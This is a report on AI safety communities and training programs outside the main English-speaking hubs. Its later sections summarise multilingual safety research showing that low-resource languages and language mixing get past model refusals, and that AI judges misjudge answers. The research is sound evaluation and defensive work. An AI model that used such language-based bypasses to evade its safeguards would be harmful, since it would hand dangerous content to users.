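# AI safety organizations and communities in Europe and outside the main English-speaking centers

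## Where AI safety's people, money and institutions are

AI safety is work to prevent advanced AI from causing serious harm through loss of human control, catastrophic misuse (such as a chatbot helping someone make a biological weapon) or large accidents. Roughly 1,100 people worked full time at organizations devoted to it in 2025. Most of them are generally thought to live around San Francisco Bay or in London and nearby Oxford and Cambridge, though there seems to be no published count by city. Smaller communities have formed in cities such as Zurich, Prague, Tokyo, Singapore, Buenos Aires and Sydney.

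### The work and who does it

Technical researchers study the AI systems themselves. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) is a useful overview of their work. They assess risks, which includes testing what a system can do and judging how likely people are to lose control of it. They also look for ways to build systems that do what their designers specified, to verify that they do, and to control them once they are running.

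Policy researchers, whose work is also called AI governance, draft rules and standards and advise the officials who apply them. Advocates try to persuade the public and legislators through methods ranging from briefings to street protests. Field-builders recruit and support new people by running courses, student groups, fellowships and shared offices.

AI safety work happens in several kinds of organization. AI companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have their own safety teams. Independent nonprofits also do research, including METR, which tests what AI models can do without human help. Universities house research groups, think tanks write policy, and several governments have set up AI safety institutes, which test advanced models or advise the state on their risks. The field also includes donors and many small volunteer groups. The directory AISafety.com sorts the field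 into 16 categories, which its makers list in *Map of AI Safety v2*. Advocacy, forecasting, funding and podcasts each have their own category.

### What the counts show

The most useful public headcount is *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), a forum post that lists organizations and estimates the full-time staff at each. It counts about 600 people in technical work and 500 in non-technical work, up from 300 and 100 in 2022. The faster growth in non-technical work matters outside the hubs (the city regions where organizations, funders and jobs cluster), because policy work has to happen wherever there is a government to advise.

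The tables don't list locations, but the largest entry in each is a government body. The UK's AI Security Institute has 50 technical staff, and the European AI Office, the European Commission body that supervises general-purpose AI models, also has 50. Technical groups outside the English-speaking countries are few and small. Yaodong Yang's group at Peking University has 10 people, and the Alignment of Complex Systems group in Prague has five.

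The post estimates staff numbers from the websites of organizations found with an AI research tool, and readers soon spotted errors in both directions. A member of the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley put its technical staff at about 18, where the table has 10. The same reader pointed out that many academics do safety research without belonging to a safety organization, and that many Chinese groups were missing. A researcher at Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence thought that perhaps a quarter of its work bore on the relevant risks, though the table counts 25 staff there. Another reader noted that the tables left out Good Ancestors in Australia, Pour Demain in Switzerland and the Centre for Future Generations in Brussels, none of which the post's author had come across. Such omissions probably affect mostly small organizations far from the hubs, so the tables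 may make the field look somewhat more concentrated than it is.

A better count may come from MATS, a training program for safety researchers. In spring 2026 it had a contractor map the field's organizations, headcounts and spending, and it planned to publish a report later that year. Double counting was a problem there too, since some people hold posts at several organizations.

*What 3,654 job postings tell us about talent needs in AI* (Zurek, 2026) covers three years of AI safety postings on the job board of 80,000 Hours, a career-advice organization. Anthropic, a San Francisco company, placed 253 of them and the UK institute 215, which together make up about one posting in eight. The UK institute also placed more than half of the 386 public-sector postings. Most public-sector jobs were in the US and UK, with a few in Singapore, Australia and the EU. The board is in English, so it is bound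 to underrepresent jobs in other languages, and it misses the many jobs that are never advertised. Zurek did not sort the postings by city. The only tally by city is in an undated and probably old forum comment under *Alignment-related jobs outside of London/SF*. It counted 112 roles then on the same board, of which 61 were in San Francisco, 16 in London and 35 elsewhere or remote.

Research papers give a much flatter picture. ETO's *Research Almanac*, a database from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, covers English-language articles from 2019 to 2024. These are the figures from its page on *AI safety*:

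| Country | Articles | Share of all articles | Share of top-cited articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 11,829 | 21% | 30% |
| China | 6,772 | 12% | 16% |
| Germany | 2,588 | 5% | 5% |
| United Kingdom | 2,471 | 4% | 6% |
| India | 2,327 | 4% | 2% |
| Canada | 1,486 | 3% | 4% |
| Australia | 1,186 | 2% | 4% |

Germany comes out slightly ahead of Britain, even though only Britain has a hub. But the database defines the field very broadly. The percentages imply about 56,000 articles in six years, far more than 1,100 people could write. The prominent clusters in ETO's *The state of global AI safety research* include algorithmic fairness, gender bias and explainable machine learning, and many people at the organizations above would call little of that AI safety. ETO also warns that its figures for China are especially shaky because they leave out Chinese-language work. Still, the table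 shows that Germany, India and China have many academics working near the subject, nearly all of them outside the organizations in the headcount.

The closest thing to data on where people interested in AI safety live is a survey of effective altruism, a movement devoted to finding the most effective ways to do good, from which much early AI safety funding and organizing came. Elsey and Moss, in *EA Survey 2024*, found 34.4% of respondents in the US, 13.5% in the UK, 32% in the rest of Europe and 20% elsewhere. London had 6.7% and the Bay Area 5.7%, and a majority lived outside the major hubs. About 7% lived in low- and middle-income countries. European respondents outside the UK were much more likely to be students than American ones (28.2% against 15.5%). The survey is an imperfect guide to interest in AI safety, because many effective altruists work on global health or animal welfare,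 and an energetic local organizer can inflate a small country's numbers by getting everyone to respond.

*Bryce Robertson's Shortform* reports more than 100 in-person AI safety communities around the world, and the directory *In-person AI safety communities* includes groups in Hungary, Bulgaria, Vietnam, Colombia, Brazil and the United Arab Emirates. A listed community may be a staffed office or a monthly discussion group, so the number of communities is a poor measure of capacity.

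Together, these counts suggest that interest in AI safety is fairly widespread, while paid jobs are concentrated in fewer places. In Budapest, for example, it is easier to find an AI safety reading group than an employer in the field.

Funding is harder to locate by country. *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a digest that the funding platform Manifund last updated on November 1, 2026, describes the field's funders for grant seekers, prospective donors and people who hope to work in grantmaking. It includes Coefficient Giving, the US philanthropic funder formerly called Open Philanthropy and long the largest donor to AI safety. Another fund makes smaller grants, of $5,000 to $200,000, to individuals, independent researchers and new projects. Many of the bulletin's figures are best guesses, and some money appears twice because funders give to one another. The bulletin sorts grants by donor, so it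 doesn't show how much money reaches each country.

### How the Bay Area and London became hubs

The Bay Area had the AI companies, early donors, and two leading universities, Stanford and Berkeley. The donors seem to have mattered a good deal. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the oldest safety organizations, and the charity evaluator GiveWell both started elsewhere and moved there to be near their funders. This concentration then attracted more people and organizations. Constellation, a research center in Berkeley, claims in an advertisement on The Impact Job that its workspace hosts over 200 people a week from dozens of safety organizations, so a researcher there can change employers without moving to a new workplace.

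DeepMind was founded in London in 2010 and is now part of Google. According to *From Turing to Tomorrow*, a history of British AI regulation, the company's progress began to raise worries in the UK about catastrophic risk from around 2012. Oxford had the Future of Humanity Institute from 2005 to 2024, and Cambridge got its Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in 2012. The government set up the AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and later renamed it the AI Security Institute, as OECD's *AI Security Institute (formerly AI Safety Institute, AISI)* (2026) records. The institute hired from DeepMind and other leading laboratories, which CEPA's *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards* credits with helping it win the companies' trust. It has £360 million in government funding, according to News Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times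 report. When Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from the public in April 2026, the institute was the only government organization outside the US to get access for safety testing.

Few other cities could repeat this, because field-builders can't arrange for a large AI company or a wealthy local donor. A government institute is more feasible, and several countries have tried one.

### The summits and the state institutes

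Governments took up AI safety together through a series of summits:

- Britain hosted the first, the AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park in November 2023.
- South Korea and Britain held the next in Seoul in May 2024; that same week Britain announced that its institute would open an office overseas, as BusinessCloud reported, and the city it had picked was San Francisco.
- France hosted the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025, with more weight on investment and less on safety.
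- India hosted the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026, the first in the Global South, meaning the lower- and middle-income countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America.

The state institutes developed alongside the summits, and in 2024 several governments linked theirs in an international network. Officials and scientists use the network to compare methods, but it has no authority over companies. According to Centre for Future Generations' *The AI Safety Institute Network*, members mostly work on testing models, setting standards and coordinating with each other, though they differ in which risks they study. British officials promised to publish their best practice on evaluating models at the network's meeting due in July 2026, according to Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026).

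The case for having many such institutes is that governments hold national security information that companies lack. The drawback, which CEPA also raises, is that companies could face overlapping and inconsistent tests. The institutes also differ greatly from one another. News Times reports that Australia, Canada, China, France, India, Japan and Singapore have all formed bodies similar to the British one, but even the American counterpart was due to receive only about $10 million in 2026. A local organizer can therefore infer little from the existence of a national institute about whether it will hire anyone.

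### What a builder elsewhere has to do

Someone starting an AI safety organization in Warsaw or Bogotá first has to find and train a few capable people, but most of the senior researchers who could supervise them live in other countries. Much of the reading is in English, and arguments that persuade people in Berkeley may need to be adapted as well as translated to persuade a Polish ministry. The largest donors are abroad and may never have heard of the founder. If the training goes well, the best graduates will get offers from London or San Francisco. Keeping them usually takes an anchor institution, a permanent and funded body such as a laboratory that can employ senior people.

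Every place shares those tasks, but the routes to influence depend on what is already there. Brussels has a regulator short of technical expertise, France has an AI company that its government wants to protect, and India has an enormous supply of engineers. Newcomers in Japan, South Korea, Singapore and Taiwan have to find a role alongside capable ministries and large technology firms, while much of Africa and Latin America has few permanent institutions to work with. Australia and New Zealand have small communities with comparatively easy access to their politicians. The headcounts do not show whether the field's concentration in two hubs makes AI less safe.

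## Starting a local group and training the first researchers

An AI safety community usually starts with a few people who meet to read about the subject and debate it. Those who stay interested take an introductory course, and some go on to a bootcamp, which is a week or more of full-time teaching. After that they need a project with a supervisor, which may lead to a first paper and possibly a job. Europe already has programs for each of these steps, so a group in a new city only has to provide the early steps itself and can send its members elsewhere for the rest.

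### The first meetings and the first course

Volunteers can run a reading group for almost nothing, and members who meet in person and speak their own language are more likely to stay involved than people reading alone. For comparison, the Good Food Institute, a nonprofit that promotes alternatives to meat, gives each of its local groups about $1,000 a year in basic funding. A reading group also helps the organizer find problems before registering a nonprofit. If nobody comes, the organizer may have picked the wrong city or may be running the meetings badly.

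Members can then take an online course together. BlueDot Impact runs the best-known ones, and its *2022 AI Alignment Course Impact* follows up one class. (Alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals their designers intend.) BlueDot received 450 applications and made 342 offers. Its staff later looked up all 342 people online and judged that 18 had been working on AI safety when they joined the course, and that 123 were by then doing so more or less full time.

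Of these 105 people, 85 had written in their applications that they wanted to work in AI safety and had some idea of how to get there. The other 20 had expressed no such interest, and BlueDot believes that most of them would be doing something else without the course. For a local organizer, 20 is probably the safer number of new people to plan with.

### Three routes to a national organization

Eventually, someone wants a national organization. Ministries and universities need a single contact, and a national body can also teach in the national language and connect isolated groups. Founders in Europe have three main ways to set one up.

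State funding is the fastest route. The British government started its AI Safety Institute with £100 million, which no volunteer group could match. But such an institute depends on continued political support, and most European bureaucracies move slowly. This route suits someone who already knows the relevant officials.

Volunteers can also start at the national level with almost no money, as AI Safety Bulgaria did. A few people founded it in 2024 and began with courses for the whole country, and by mid-2025 they were building an in-person network in Sofia. This order makes sense in a small country where no single city has enough interested people for a good weekly meeting.

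Alternatively, a city group can expand into a national organization. The closest Swiss example is from effective altruism, where EA Switzerland grew out of a group in Geneva and now has offices in Zurich. This is the least risky route for most founders, because they can judge after each step whether the next is worth taking. Where several city groups already exist, they can form a national organization just by coordinating.

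France doesn't fit any of these neatly. Students from the four *écoles normales supérieures*, a set of elite colleges, started EffiSciences as a national organization but concentrated on their own campuses. The bootcamp program ML4Good and CeSIA, now the main French AI safety organization, both grew out of EffiSciences.

The European Network for AI Safety (ENAIS) tries to connect these groups across borders. Its obvious model is the Centre for Effective Altruism, which can pay to start groups in places that have none. ENAIS has never had that kind of money, and many of the national organizations it might connect are still weak. Both ENAIS and AI Safety Bulgaria were active in 2025, but it is unclear how much either is doing now. Neighboring organizations can hold a monthly call and let others join without waiting for a funded network.

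### ML4Good and the bootcamp

ML4Good began in France in 2022. Carolina Oliveira, who helped run it, told Gaspar in a 2025 interview that its founder, Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, had tried bootcamps, hackathons, talks and online courses. Bootcamps turned out to be the cheapest way to get people to commit to AI safety full time, so the organization dropped the rest.

The format has changed little. EffiSciences' *ML for Good*, an early French prospectus, describes about 20 people in a large rented house, learning machine learning by writing code together, with talks and discussions. ML4Good (2026) still takes about 20 people at a time, now for eight days. Teaching, food and lodging are free, and participants pay for their own travel unless they need help. They do 10 to 20 hours of preparation at home. All teaching is in English, even in France.

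There are two tracks. People on the technical track write and train models, starting with how optimizers and transformers work (the transformer is the design behind most language models), and then move on to safety topics. Some of the material comes from ARENA, a longer and much more technical bootcamp. The governance track is for people going into policy, operations, media or field-building. Oliveira expected it to take about 40% of its curriculum from the technical track and to include workshops on explaining AI risk to lawmakers and the public.

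A typical camp draws 130 to 150 applications. Staff read them all without AI tools, interview about 40 people and accept 20. They added the interview because language models had made written applications hard to judge. The 15-minute interview deals mainly with what the applicant plans to do after the camp, which matters more to the staff than technical background. Most participants were originally students, but ML4Good now wants more people with work experience, partly because they are easier to place in jobs. *Experience Report ML4Good AI Governance Bootcamp Lyon May* is by a participant in the May 2026 governance camp, an Indian project manager living in Germany who had no background in machine learning.

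ML4Good's *ML4G Is Launching Its First Ever Governance Bootcamp* (2025) lists camps in Switzerland, Germany, Italy, the UK, Brazil and Colombia. In September 2025, Singapore hosted what was apparently the first camp in Asia. Segerie's CV puts the total at more than 20 and describes the program as funded by the European Commission. It also reports that alumni work at the EU AI Office, the French AI company Mistral and MATS, and that 98% of participants recommend the camp, though a recommendation rate mostly shows that people enjoyed the week. After the Lyon camp, the program scheduled four more in France and the UK for September and October 2026.

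Teachers are the first concern for anyone who wants to host a camp. Each camp needs at least one experienced teacher and two to four assistants, and Oliveira thought two new assistants would struggle with 20 participants. ML4Good prepares future head teachers by having them co-teach a camp before they lead one. Recruitment is the other persistent problem. The staff knew how to reach people who already follow AI safety but had not worked out how to find motivated people who don't.

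### AI Safety Camp and the first project

After a bootcamp, people need to try doing some research. AI Safety Camp, which began in 2018, puts them on small teams that work online. AI Safety Camp (2025) scheduled its eleventh edition for January to April 2026. Team members signed up for ten hours a week on one of 27 projects, according to Applied Adversarial Epistemics Tracker's *AI Safety Camp 11 (Virtual Edition 2026)*. They could take part from anywhere and keep their jobs.

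AI Safety Camp also needs relatively few senior people, because it considers someone qualified to lead a research project if they are a year into a PhD or have finished an earlier camp. These leads presumably provide less supervision than a professor would, but a team in Belgrade or Bangalore can start without a professor. The Cambridge AI Safety Hub runs a program somewhere between this and a bootcamp. Its 2026 researchers spent a week together in Cambridge and then worked remotely with a mentor for eight to ten weeks. The hub paid for their travel and at least $2,000 in computing costs.

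Some AI Safety Camp projects have continued after the camp ended. Ariel Gil's AI Standards Lab, which works on the technical standards behind EU rules, started as a camp project. In a testimonial for the camp, Gil guessed that it had led to full-time work in the field at least a year sooner. According to the tracker's listing, alumni have founded 10 organizations and gotten 43 jobs.

AI Safety Camp has repeatedly run short of money. The organizers had none left before the tenth edition, and they pay stipends only when they can. Manifund's *11th Edition of AI Safety Camp* estimates that $70,000 would cover three organizers and 35 projects, or $2,000 a project. Stipends of $1,500 for each project leader and $1,000 for each team member would raise the budget to $300,000 for 40 projects. In late January 2026, Remmelt Ellen was asking for $90,000 in *12th Edition of AI Safety Camp*. He had raised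 nothing on Manifund, although another fund had offered to match donations. It is unclear whether the twelfth edition is going ahead.

### What it costs to train one person

An ML4Good camp costs €30,000 on average, or €1,500 for each of 20 participants. The cheapest camp Oliveira mentioned cost €22,000, or €1,100 per participant. The most expensive cost about €40,000 for 26 participants, or about €1,540 each. The largest expense is staff, including a cook, followed by the venue.

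It isn't clear whether the average covers ML4Good's two full-time employees. If it doesn't, and they cost, say, €120,000 a year between them, they would add €10,000 to the cost of each of the 12 camps planned for 2025, bringing the cost per participant to €2,000.

The cost per person who ends up in the field is much harder to determine. The best outside estimate is for AI Safety Camp, whose organizers commissioned the consultancy Arb Research to assess it. In *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp*, Holton and Yagudin (2024) traced 101 people who had attended three of the online camps. Of these, 21 had published on AI or AI safety for the first time after the camp, not counting the camp project itself. Excluding those who already had research experience in or near AI left 8 people (7.9% of the 101) whose careers had plausibly changed because of the camp.

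They estimated that 5% to 10% of participants become new researchers through the camp. In a survey, four of the 24 people who replied called the camp pivotal, which is 17% of the replies but only 1.6% of everyone who had ever attended. Under the 5% to 10% estimate, with about 100 participants a year and a budget of $60,000 to $300,000, each new researcher would cost between $6,000 and $60,000. Arb's directors had attended the camp and saw the report before publication, though Holton did the investigation independently.

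The table lists these figures alongside BlueDot's, at £440 per student. ML4Good's figure in the last column uses AI Safety Camp's success rate, so it is only an illustration.

| Program | Cost per participant | Share who newly entered the field | Cost per new person |
|---|---|---|---|
| BlueDot course, everyone who entered | £440 | 31% (105 of 342) | £1,400 |
| BlueDot course, only those with no earlier plan | £440 | 6% (20 of 342) | £7,500 |
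| AI Safety Camp | $600–3,000 | 5–10% | $6,000–60,000 |
| ML4Good | €1,500 | 5–10% (assumed) | €15,000–30,000 |

The first two rows describe the same course, but the cost per person differs by a factor of five depending on who is counted. A funder should therefore ask how a program counts people before comparing its cost with another program's. Many people take a course, then a bootcamp, then a project, so the costs add up, and each program may count the same person as its own success. Even so, training seems cheap compared with supporting a researcher, which Holton and Yagudin estimated from one fund's grants to cost about $80,000 a year.

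### Too few supervisors

Advancing in the field is hard after the bootcamp. ARENA is selective and lasts four to five weeks, yet only 4 of 33 participants in one class went straight into AI safety jobs, while 24 more were looking for one. Many apply next for a fellowship, usually a few months of research under a mentor. Zurek reports in *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026) that many fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants. She still expected 2,000 to 2,500 people to finish one in 2026, about twice the number who worked full time in the whole field a year earlier.

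Luck plays a large part in who gets into training programs. Some receive thousands of applications, so reviewers can spend little time on each. One senior researcher compared early and later ratings of 60 junior people and found that ratings often changed by a point or more on a ten-point scale. One of the two who did best had a below-average early rating.

People rejected by a famous program may conclude that they aren't good enough and give up, when a similar program might have taken them. Zurek suggests that rejection emails list other programs and tell applicants if they came close. A local organizer can do the same in person. Some fellowships had places left over, so it is worth applying to several.

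The harder problem is finding a job after the fellowship. In late 2025 MATS Research interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders, mostly on the technical side. Many organizations had promising junior applicants but too few senior people to supervise them. More money doesn't fix this quickly, because one senior researcher can mentor only so many people well. Employers therefore look for people who need hardly any supervision, and they give the most weight to recommendations from colleagues who have worked with the candidate.

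That must be especially hard on people outside the hubs. A capable graduate in Sofia may never have worked with anyone a hiring manager in London has heard of. Mentors could write a structured evaluation of each fellow's speed, communication, independence and ability to choose promising questions, as the interviewees suggested. This would help and take little effort. AI Safety Camp's project leaders could write these too, although an evaluation carries more weight when employers already know who wrote it.

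The interviewees also expected demand for junior technical work to fall within two to five years as AI tools take over more of it. Experienced engineers got more out of the tools because they could tell when the generated code was bad. If this forecast is right, a new program that teaches people only to carry out someone else's experiments prepares them for a shrinking set of jobs.

### Does the field need more junior researchers?

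Some critics think the field already trains more researchers than it can use. In *Do AI Safety Talent Programmes Work*, Thomas-Walters (2026) checked what 17 programs publish about their results, including MATS, ARENA, BlueDot and AI Safety Camp. Such programs have received at least $70 million in total. None of the 17 had published a comparison between its participants and similar people who didn't take part, and only two reported response rates for the surveys behind their claims.

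She argues that a job placement adds someone to the field only if the person would not have got there anyway and the employer would not have found someone equally good. She doubts that the first condition holds for many fellows. In MATS's own alumni survey, 30% said they would have taken part without a stipend, and people that keen would probably have found another way in. The second condition usually fails if junior researchers are plentiful and supervisors scarce, because an employer who loses one candidate can hire another.

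Ryan Kidd of MATS replied that the program exists mainly to get strong people into the field sooner, and that saving a year matters if very powerful AI is close. He also pointed to new organizations. The founder of Apollo Research, a London group that tests AI models for deception, has said it would not exist without MATS. Founders matter because they create jobs instead of competing for them. Other readers noted that a fellowship saves employers from screening applicants themselves, and that a course may steer people away from research and toward operations or policy jobs that are harder to fill.

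Someone who has worked with ML4Good said the camp is run mostly for its best three participants, who may well achieve more than the other 12 or so combined. A study of borderline applicants would miss them. Thomas-Walters answered that outstanding people are also the most likely to succeed without any program. That seems right, though it applies less in a country where nobody has told them the field exists.

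The evidence so far supports the critics on junior researchers in the hubs. The interviews show a shortage of supervisors, and nobody has published good evidence of a shortage of juniors. The case is less clear for a program in Bulgaria or Colombia. Its participants have fewer other ways into the field, so more of them probably would not have entered without it. But if its best graduate takes a London job that an equally good person would have filled, the field is no larger. A new program does more good if it creates jobs at home or trains people for jobs that employers struggle to fill, which Zurek says include research managers, senior operations staff and field-builders. Research managers don't need to be outstanding researchers, so the role is a realistic goal for experienced people from industry.

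Programs could also find out fairly cheaply whether they make a difference. Thomas-Walters proposes comparing applicants who only just got in with those who only just missed, since the two groups should be nearly equal in ability, and counting how many in each group work full time on AI safety 18 months later. ML4Good is well placed to try this because it interviews and turns down about 20 people for every camp. A single camp is too small to show much, but a year of 12 camps would give about 240 people in each group. ML4Good has since published its own impact assessment and said that it aims to follow up rejected applicants from its next cohort. A new program can prepare for the same study by keeping its application scores and asking applicants for permission to use them.

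## Working across languages and cultures

People in AI safety work mostly in English, so newcomers who speak other languages have to read, apply and interview in a second language. Officials and voters expect to hear the case for AI safety in their own language, and some of the field's central ideas sound foreign or suspicious even in a perfect translation. But organizations outside the hubs also have an advantage, because people who speak other languages can find failures in AI models that English speakers miss.

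### Entering the field in a second language

Environmental science has good data on how much working in English slows non-native speakers. Amano, Ramírez-Castañeda and colleagues surveyed 908 researchers of eight nationalities (*The manifold costs of being a non-native English speaker in science*, 2023). Among those with only one English-language paper, people from countries with low English proficiency, such as Japan and Nepal, took 91% longer than native speakers to read a paper in English. People from countries with moderate proficiency, such as Spain and Bolivia, took 47% longer. For a PhD student, the extra reading time can add up to 19 working days a year.

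Over a third of researchers in both groups of non-native English speakers had a paper rejected because of its English, compared with 14% of native speakers. About 30% of early-career Japanese and Spanish researchers often or always skipped English-language conferences because of the language, and about half avoided giving talks.

The survey probably understates the barrier, because it covered only people who had already published in English. But AI tools have made writing and translating much easier since 2023. They help less in conversation, so an interview like ML4Good's favors applicants who speak English well. A program could offer the interview in the applicant's own language or send the questions beforehand.

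Some organizers translate introductory readings or teach in the local language, and the Observatorio de Riesgos Catastróficos Globales, based in Spain, writes about catastrophic risk in Spanish. Nobody seems to have published figures on how many people such efforts have brought into AI safety. *Bioinformatics in Español*, an article about Spanish-language training in another field, points out that using English as a shared language gives researchers standard technical terms and makes collaboration easier. A sensible compromise is to teach the first course in the local language and introduce the English terms along the way, since anyone who continues will need them.

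### Words that translate badly

The term "AI safety" is hard to translate because German *Sicherheit*, French *sécurité*, Spanish *seguridad* and Chinese *anquan* can all mean either "safety" or "security". An official in Berlin who hears *KI-Sicherheit* may well think of hackers and refer a visitor to the cybersecurity agency. French also has *sûreté*, which nuclear engineers use for preventing accidents, but most people wouldn't connect it with AI. Naming the harm, such as losing control of an AI system, is usually clearer.

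The ambiguity can also help, because governments have become more interested in security. When Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, the change was barely noticeable in German, which uses the same word for "safety" and "security".

Governments are using the word "safety" less in English too. Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2026), in *For People, Planet, and Progress*, counted 15 references to "AI safety" in the declaration from the first AI summit, 14 in Seoul's, six in Paris's and none in New Delhi's, which used "secure and trusted AI" instead. A working group at the New Delhi summit still proposed a shared "AI Safety Commons" for testing, so the change in wording doesn't mean governments have stopped caring about safety. But organizers should check which term a ministry uses before preparing materials for it.

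### The complaint that extinction talk is a distraction

Critics such as Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres argue that talk of human extinction draws attention, money and legitimacy away from work on the harm AI systems already do to marginalized people. They also see extinction as a Silicon Valley concern that the rest of the world has no reason to share. Their criticism is especially persuasive in Latin America, where debate about AI is mostly about bias, jobs, surveillance and dependence on foreign companies, and where most of the money for AI safety comes from American donors close to effective altruism.

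One reply is that both concerns call for some of the same things, such as independent testing and officials who understand the technology. This is less convincing for funding, since a foundation can't spend the same grant on both. Another reply is that a catastrophe would cross borders, so Brazilians and Kenyans have good reason to want a say in how others manage the risk.

A more ambitious reply connects loss of control with sovereignty. The paper "Gradual Disempowerment" argues that people could lose control without a sudden takeover, as AI makes them less and less necessary to the economy, culture and government. Latin Americans have long had a similar worry about dependency on foreigners who own the infrastructure and make the important decisions.

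Concern about sovereignty gives an organizer a good way to start a conversation about AI safety, but the two worries can lead to different policies. People concerned about sovereignty often want their region to build its own models, as the Chilean-led LatamGPT project did, and a local model can be as unsafe as a foreign one. The sovereignty argument also gives people little reason to work on engineered pandemics or a sudden AI takeover. A group that cares mainly about those risks should say so early, or people who joined over sovereignty will feel misled.

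Safety researchers and critics of extinction talk can more easily find common ground on safeguards that fail in the local language. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues, 2026) mentions a model that described toxic local products as safe for people when it answered in Hausa, a major language of Nigeria. The critics would call that a present harm, and the researchers a safeguard failure.

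### What native speakers can find

Developers test their models against lists of harms that they write mostly in English. Automated tools now search these lists faster and more cheaply than people do, but Gaikwad (2026) argues in *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* that no amount of searching will reveal a harm missing from the list. Similarly, manufacturers calibrated pulse oximeters mostly on people with light skin, and for decades the devices missed dangerously low oxygen far more often in Black patients. Noticing such a gap takes someone who knows the missing population.

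Safety tests for hate speech can't simply be translated from one language to another. A racist remark about watermelons in American English means nothing offensive in Portuguese. Researchers at the Federal University of Goiás in Brazil therefore drew on separate collections of hate speech in each language to build MiJaBench. Its 43,961 English and Portuguese prompts try to make models produce hate speech about 16 minority groups. *Safety Is Not Universal* (Brito, Rios and colleagues, 2026) reports results for 14 models from 2024 and 2025. Three models voted on whether each response was safe, and the vote matched human judgments about 90% of the time.

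How well a model resisted depended heavily on which group was targeted, varying by up to 42% within a single model. In both languages, the models protected Black people better than average and people with disabilities worse. The gaps were smaller in Portuguese, where protection for Black people was 5 points above average, compared with 12 in English. MiJaBench shows uneven protection between groups, which a single score for "hate speech" would hide. It doesn't show that safeguards are weaker in Portuguese.

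After further training on examples about other groups, a small Llama model resisted 73% of the prompts about Native Americans, up from 32%.

### Why safeguards weaken outside English

Most of the training that teaches models to refuse harmful requests is in English. It carries over fairly well to German or Japanese but much less well to low-resource languages, which have little text online for a model to learn from. Lemofouet and colleagues, who reviewed 50 studies, add that developers have few native speakers' ratings of model answers and few tests that cover local harms. Mixing languages also weakens safeguards. Many Africans mix languages in ordinary conversation, so they may get less protection even when they aren't trying to get around the safeguards.

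*Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (Aziz, Hanif and Koto, 2026) examines the internal activity of three small, older models. The models refused 87.9% of harmful requests in high-resource languages but only 43.9% in low-resource ones such as Swahili, Yoruba and Khmer. They seemed to detect harm in the low-resource languages too, since the internal activity that marks a harmful request in high-resource languages also appeared there. But it was weaker, so it often didn't reach the level that goes with a refusal.

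The researchers then recalibrated the models with 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples per language. This worked better than two existing methods at getting the models to refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones. If the method also works on larger models, a few native speakers could write the examples needed for their language in a day or two.

### How large the gap is now

The gap has become small in the best models. In 2023, Yong and colleagues reported a 79% success rate in getting around GPT-4's safeguards with low-resource languages. Azime, Alabi and colleagues (2026), in *AfriGuard*, tested much newer models in ten African languages, with about 2,000 prompts per language that native speakers had checked. They used another model to score the responses out of 100 for safety and for the quality of the language:

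| Model | Safety, African languages | Safety, English | Language quality, African languages | Language quality, English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 96.7 | 98.8 | 86.2 | 99.0 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 82.7 | 87.8 | 69.0 | 93.3 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 68.5 | 87.5 | 46.8 | 73.5 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 47.1 | 66.9 | 6.4 | 53.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32.2 | 76.0 | 8.4 | 74.1 |

The judge was also an OpenAI model, which may have biased the results in GPT-5.6 Luna's favor. The last three are open-weight models, which anyone can download, and their gaps are far larger.

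The language scores matter because a garbled answer can be mistaken for a refusal. If the user gets no help only because the model writes bad Oromo, the model could become more dangerous as its Oromo improves, unless its safeguards improve too.

*TukaBench* (Akinode, Li and colleagues, 2026) therefore counted off-target answers separately from refusals in seven African languages. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused less often in these languages than in English (53.6% against 76.0%), but it gave harmful answers about 2% of the time in both. When it didn't refuse in the African languages, it mostly gave off-target answers. The share of harmful answers rose from 5.8% in English to 9.3% in the African languages for GPT-5.2, and from 13.9% to 32.6% for Claude Haiku 4.5.

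An organization should be careful about presenting this work as protection against catastrophe. GPT-5.6 Luna has almost no gap left, and most of these tests concern crime, abuse and hate speech rather than weapons. The catastrophe argument is stronger for open-weight models, but the work is worth doing for people who use AI in Hausa or Amharic every day, whether or not it prevents a catastrophe.

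### The state institutes' joint tests

The international network of AI safety institutes has also tested models across languages. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes an exercise that Singapore led with institutes and government offices from Japan, Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Kenya, South Korea and Britain. The participants translated over 6,000 prompts and tested two older open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages. Human reviewers found an average of 85% of one model's answers acceptable and 74% of the other's. Results in other languages were generally within 10 to 15% of those in English. The models were weakest at resisting attempts to get around their safeguards, and they did worse on privacy in English than in other languages.

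These figures come from a single run with few reviewers, so small differences between languages mean little. A separate Singaporean exercise in ten Asia-Pacific languages showed a similar pattern. *Global Index on Responsible AI* (2026) reports that testers broke through safeguards more often in regional languages than in English.

The institutes' follow-up tested agents (models that can use tools such as email) on fraud and leaks of sensitive information. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports average pass rates across nine languages of 46% for a large closed model and 23% for a smaller open-weight one. English scored barely higher than the other languages, and there was no consistent pattern by language. Some of the failures had little to do with safety, since the agents also failed about 30% of the harmless tasks in English.

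Both exercises used AI judges alongside human reviewers, but the judges could not easily replace native speakers. In the first exercise, the judge disagreed with reviewers on 18.9% of the Japanese answers and 15.0% of the Telugu ones. It often misjudged answers that opened with a warning but then gave the harmful information. In the agent tests, disagreement ranged from 15% to 41%, depending on the judge and the language.

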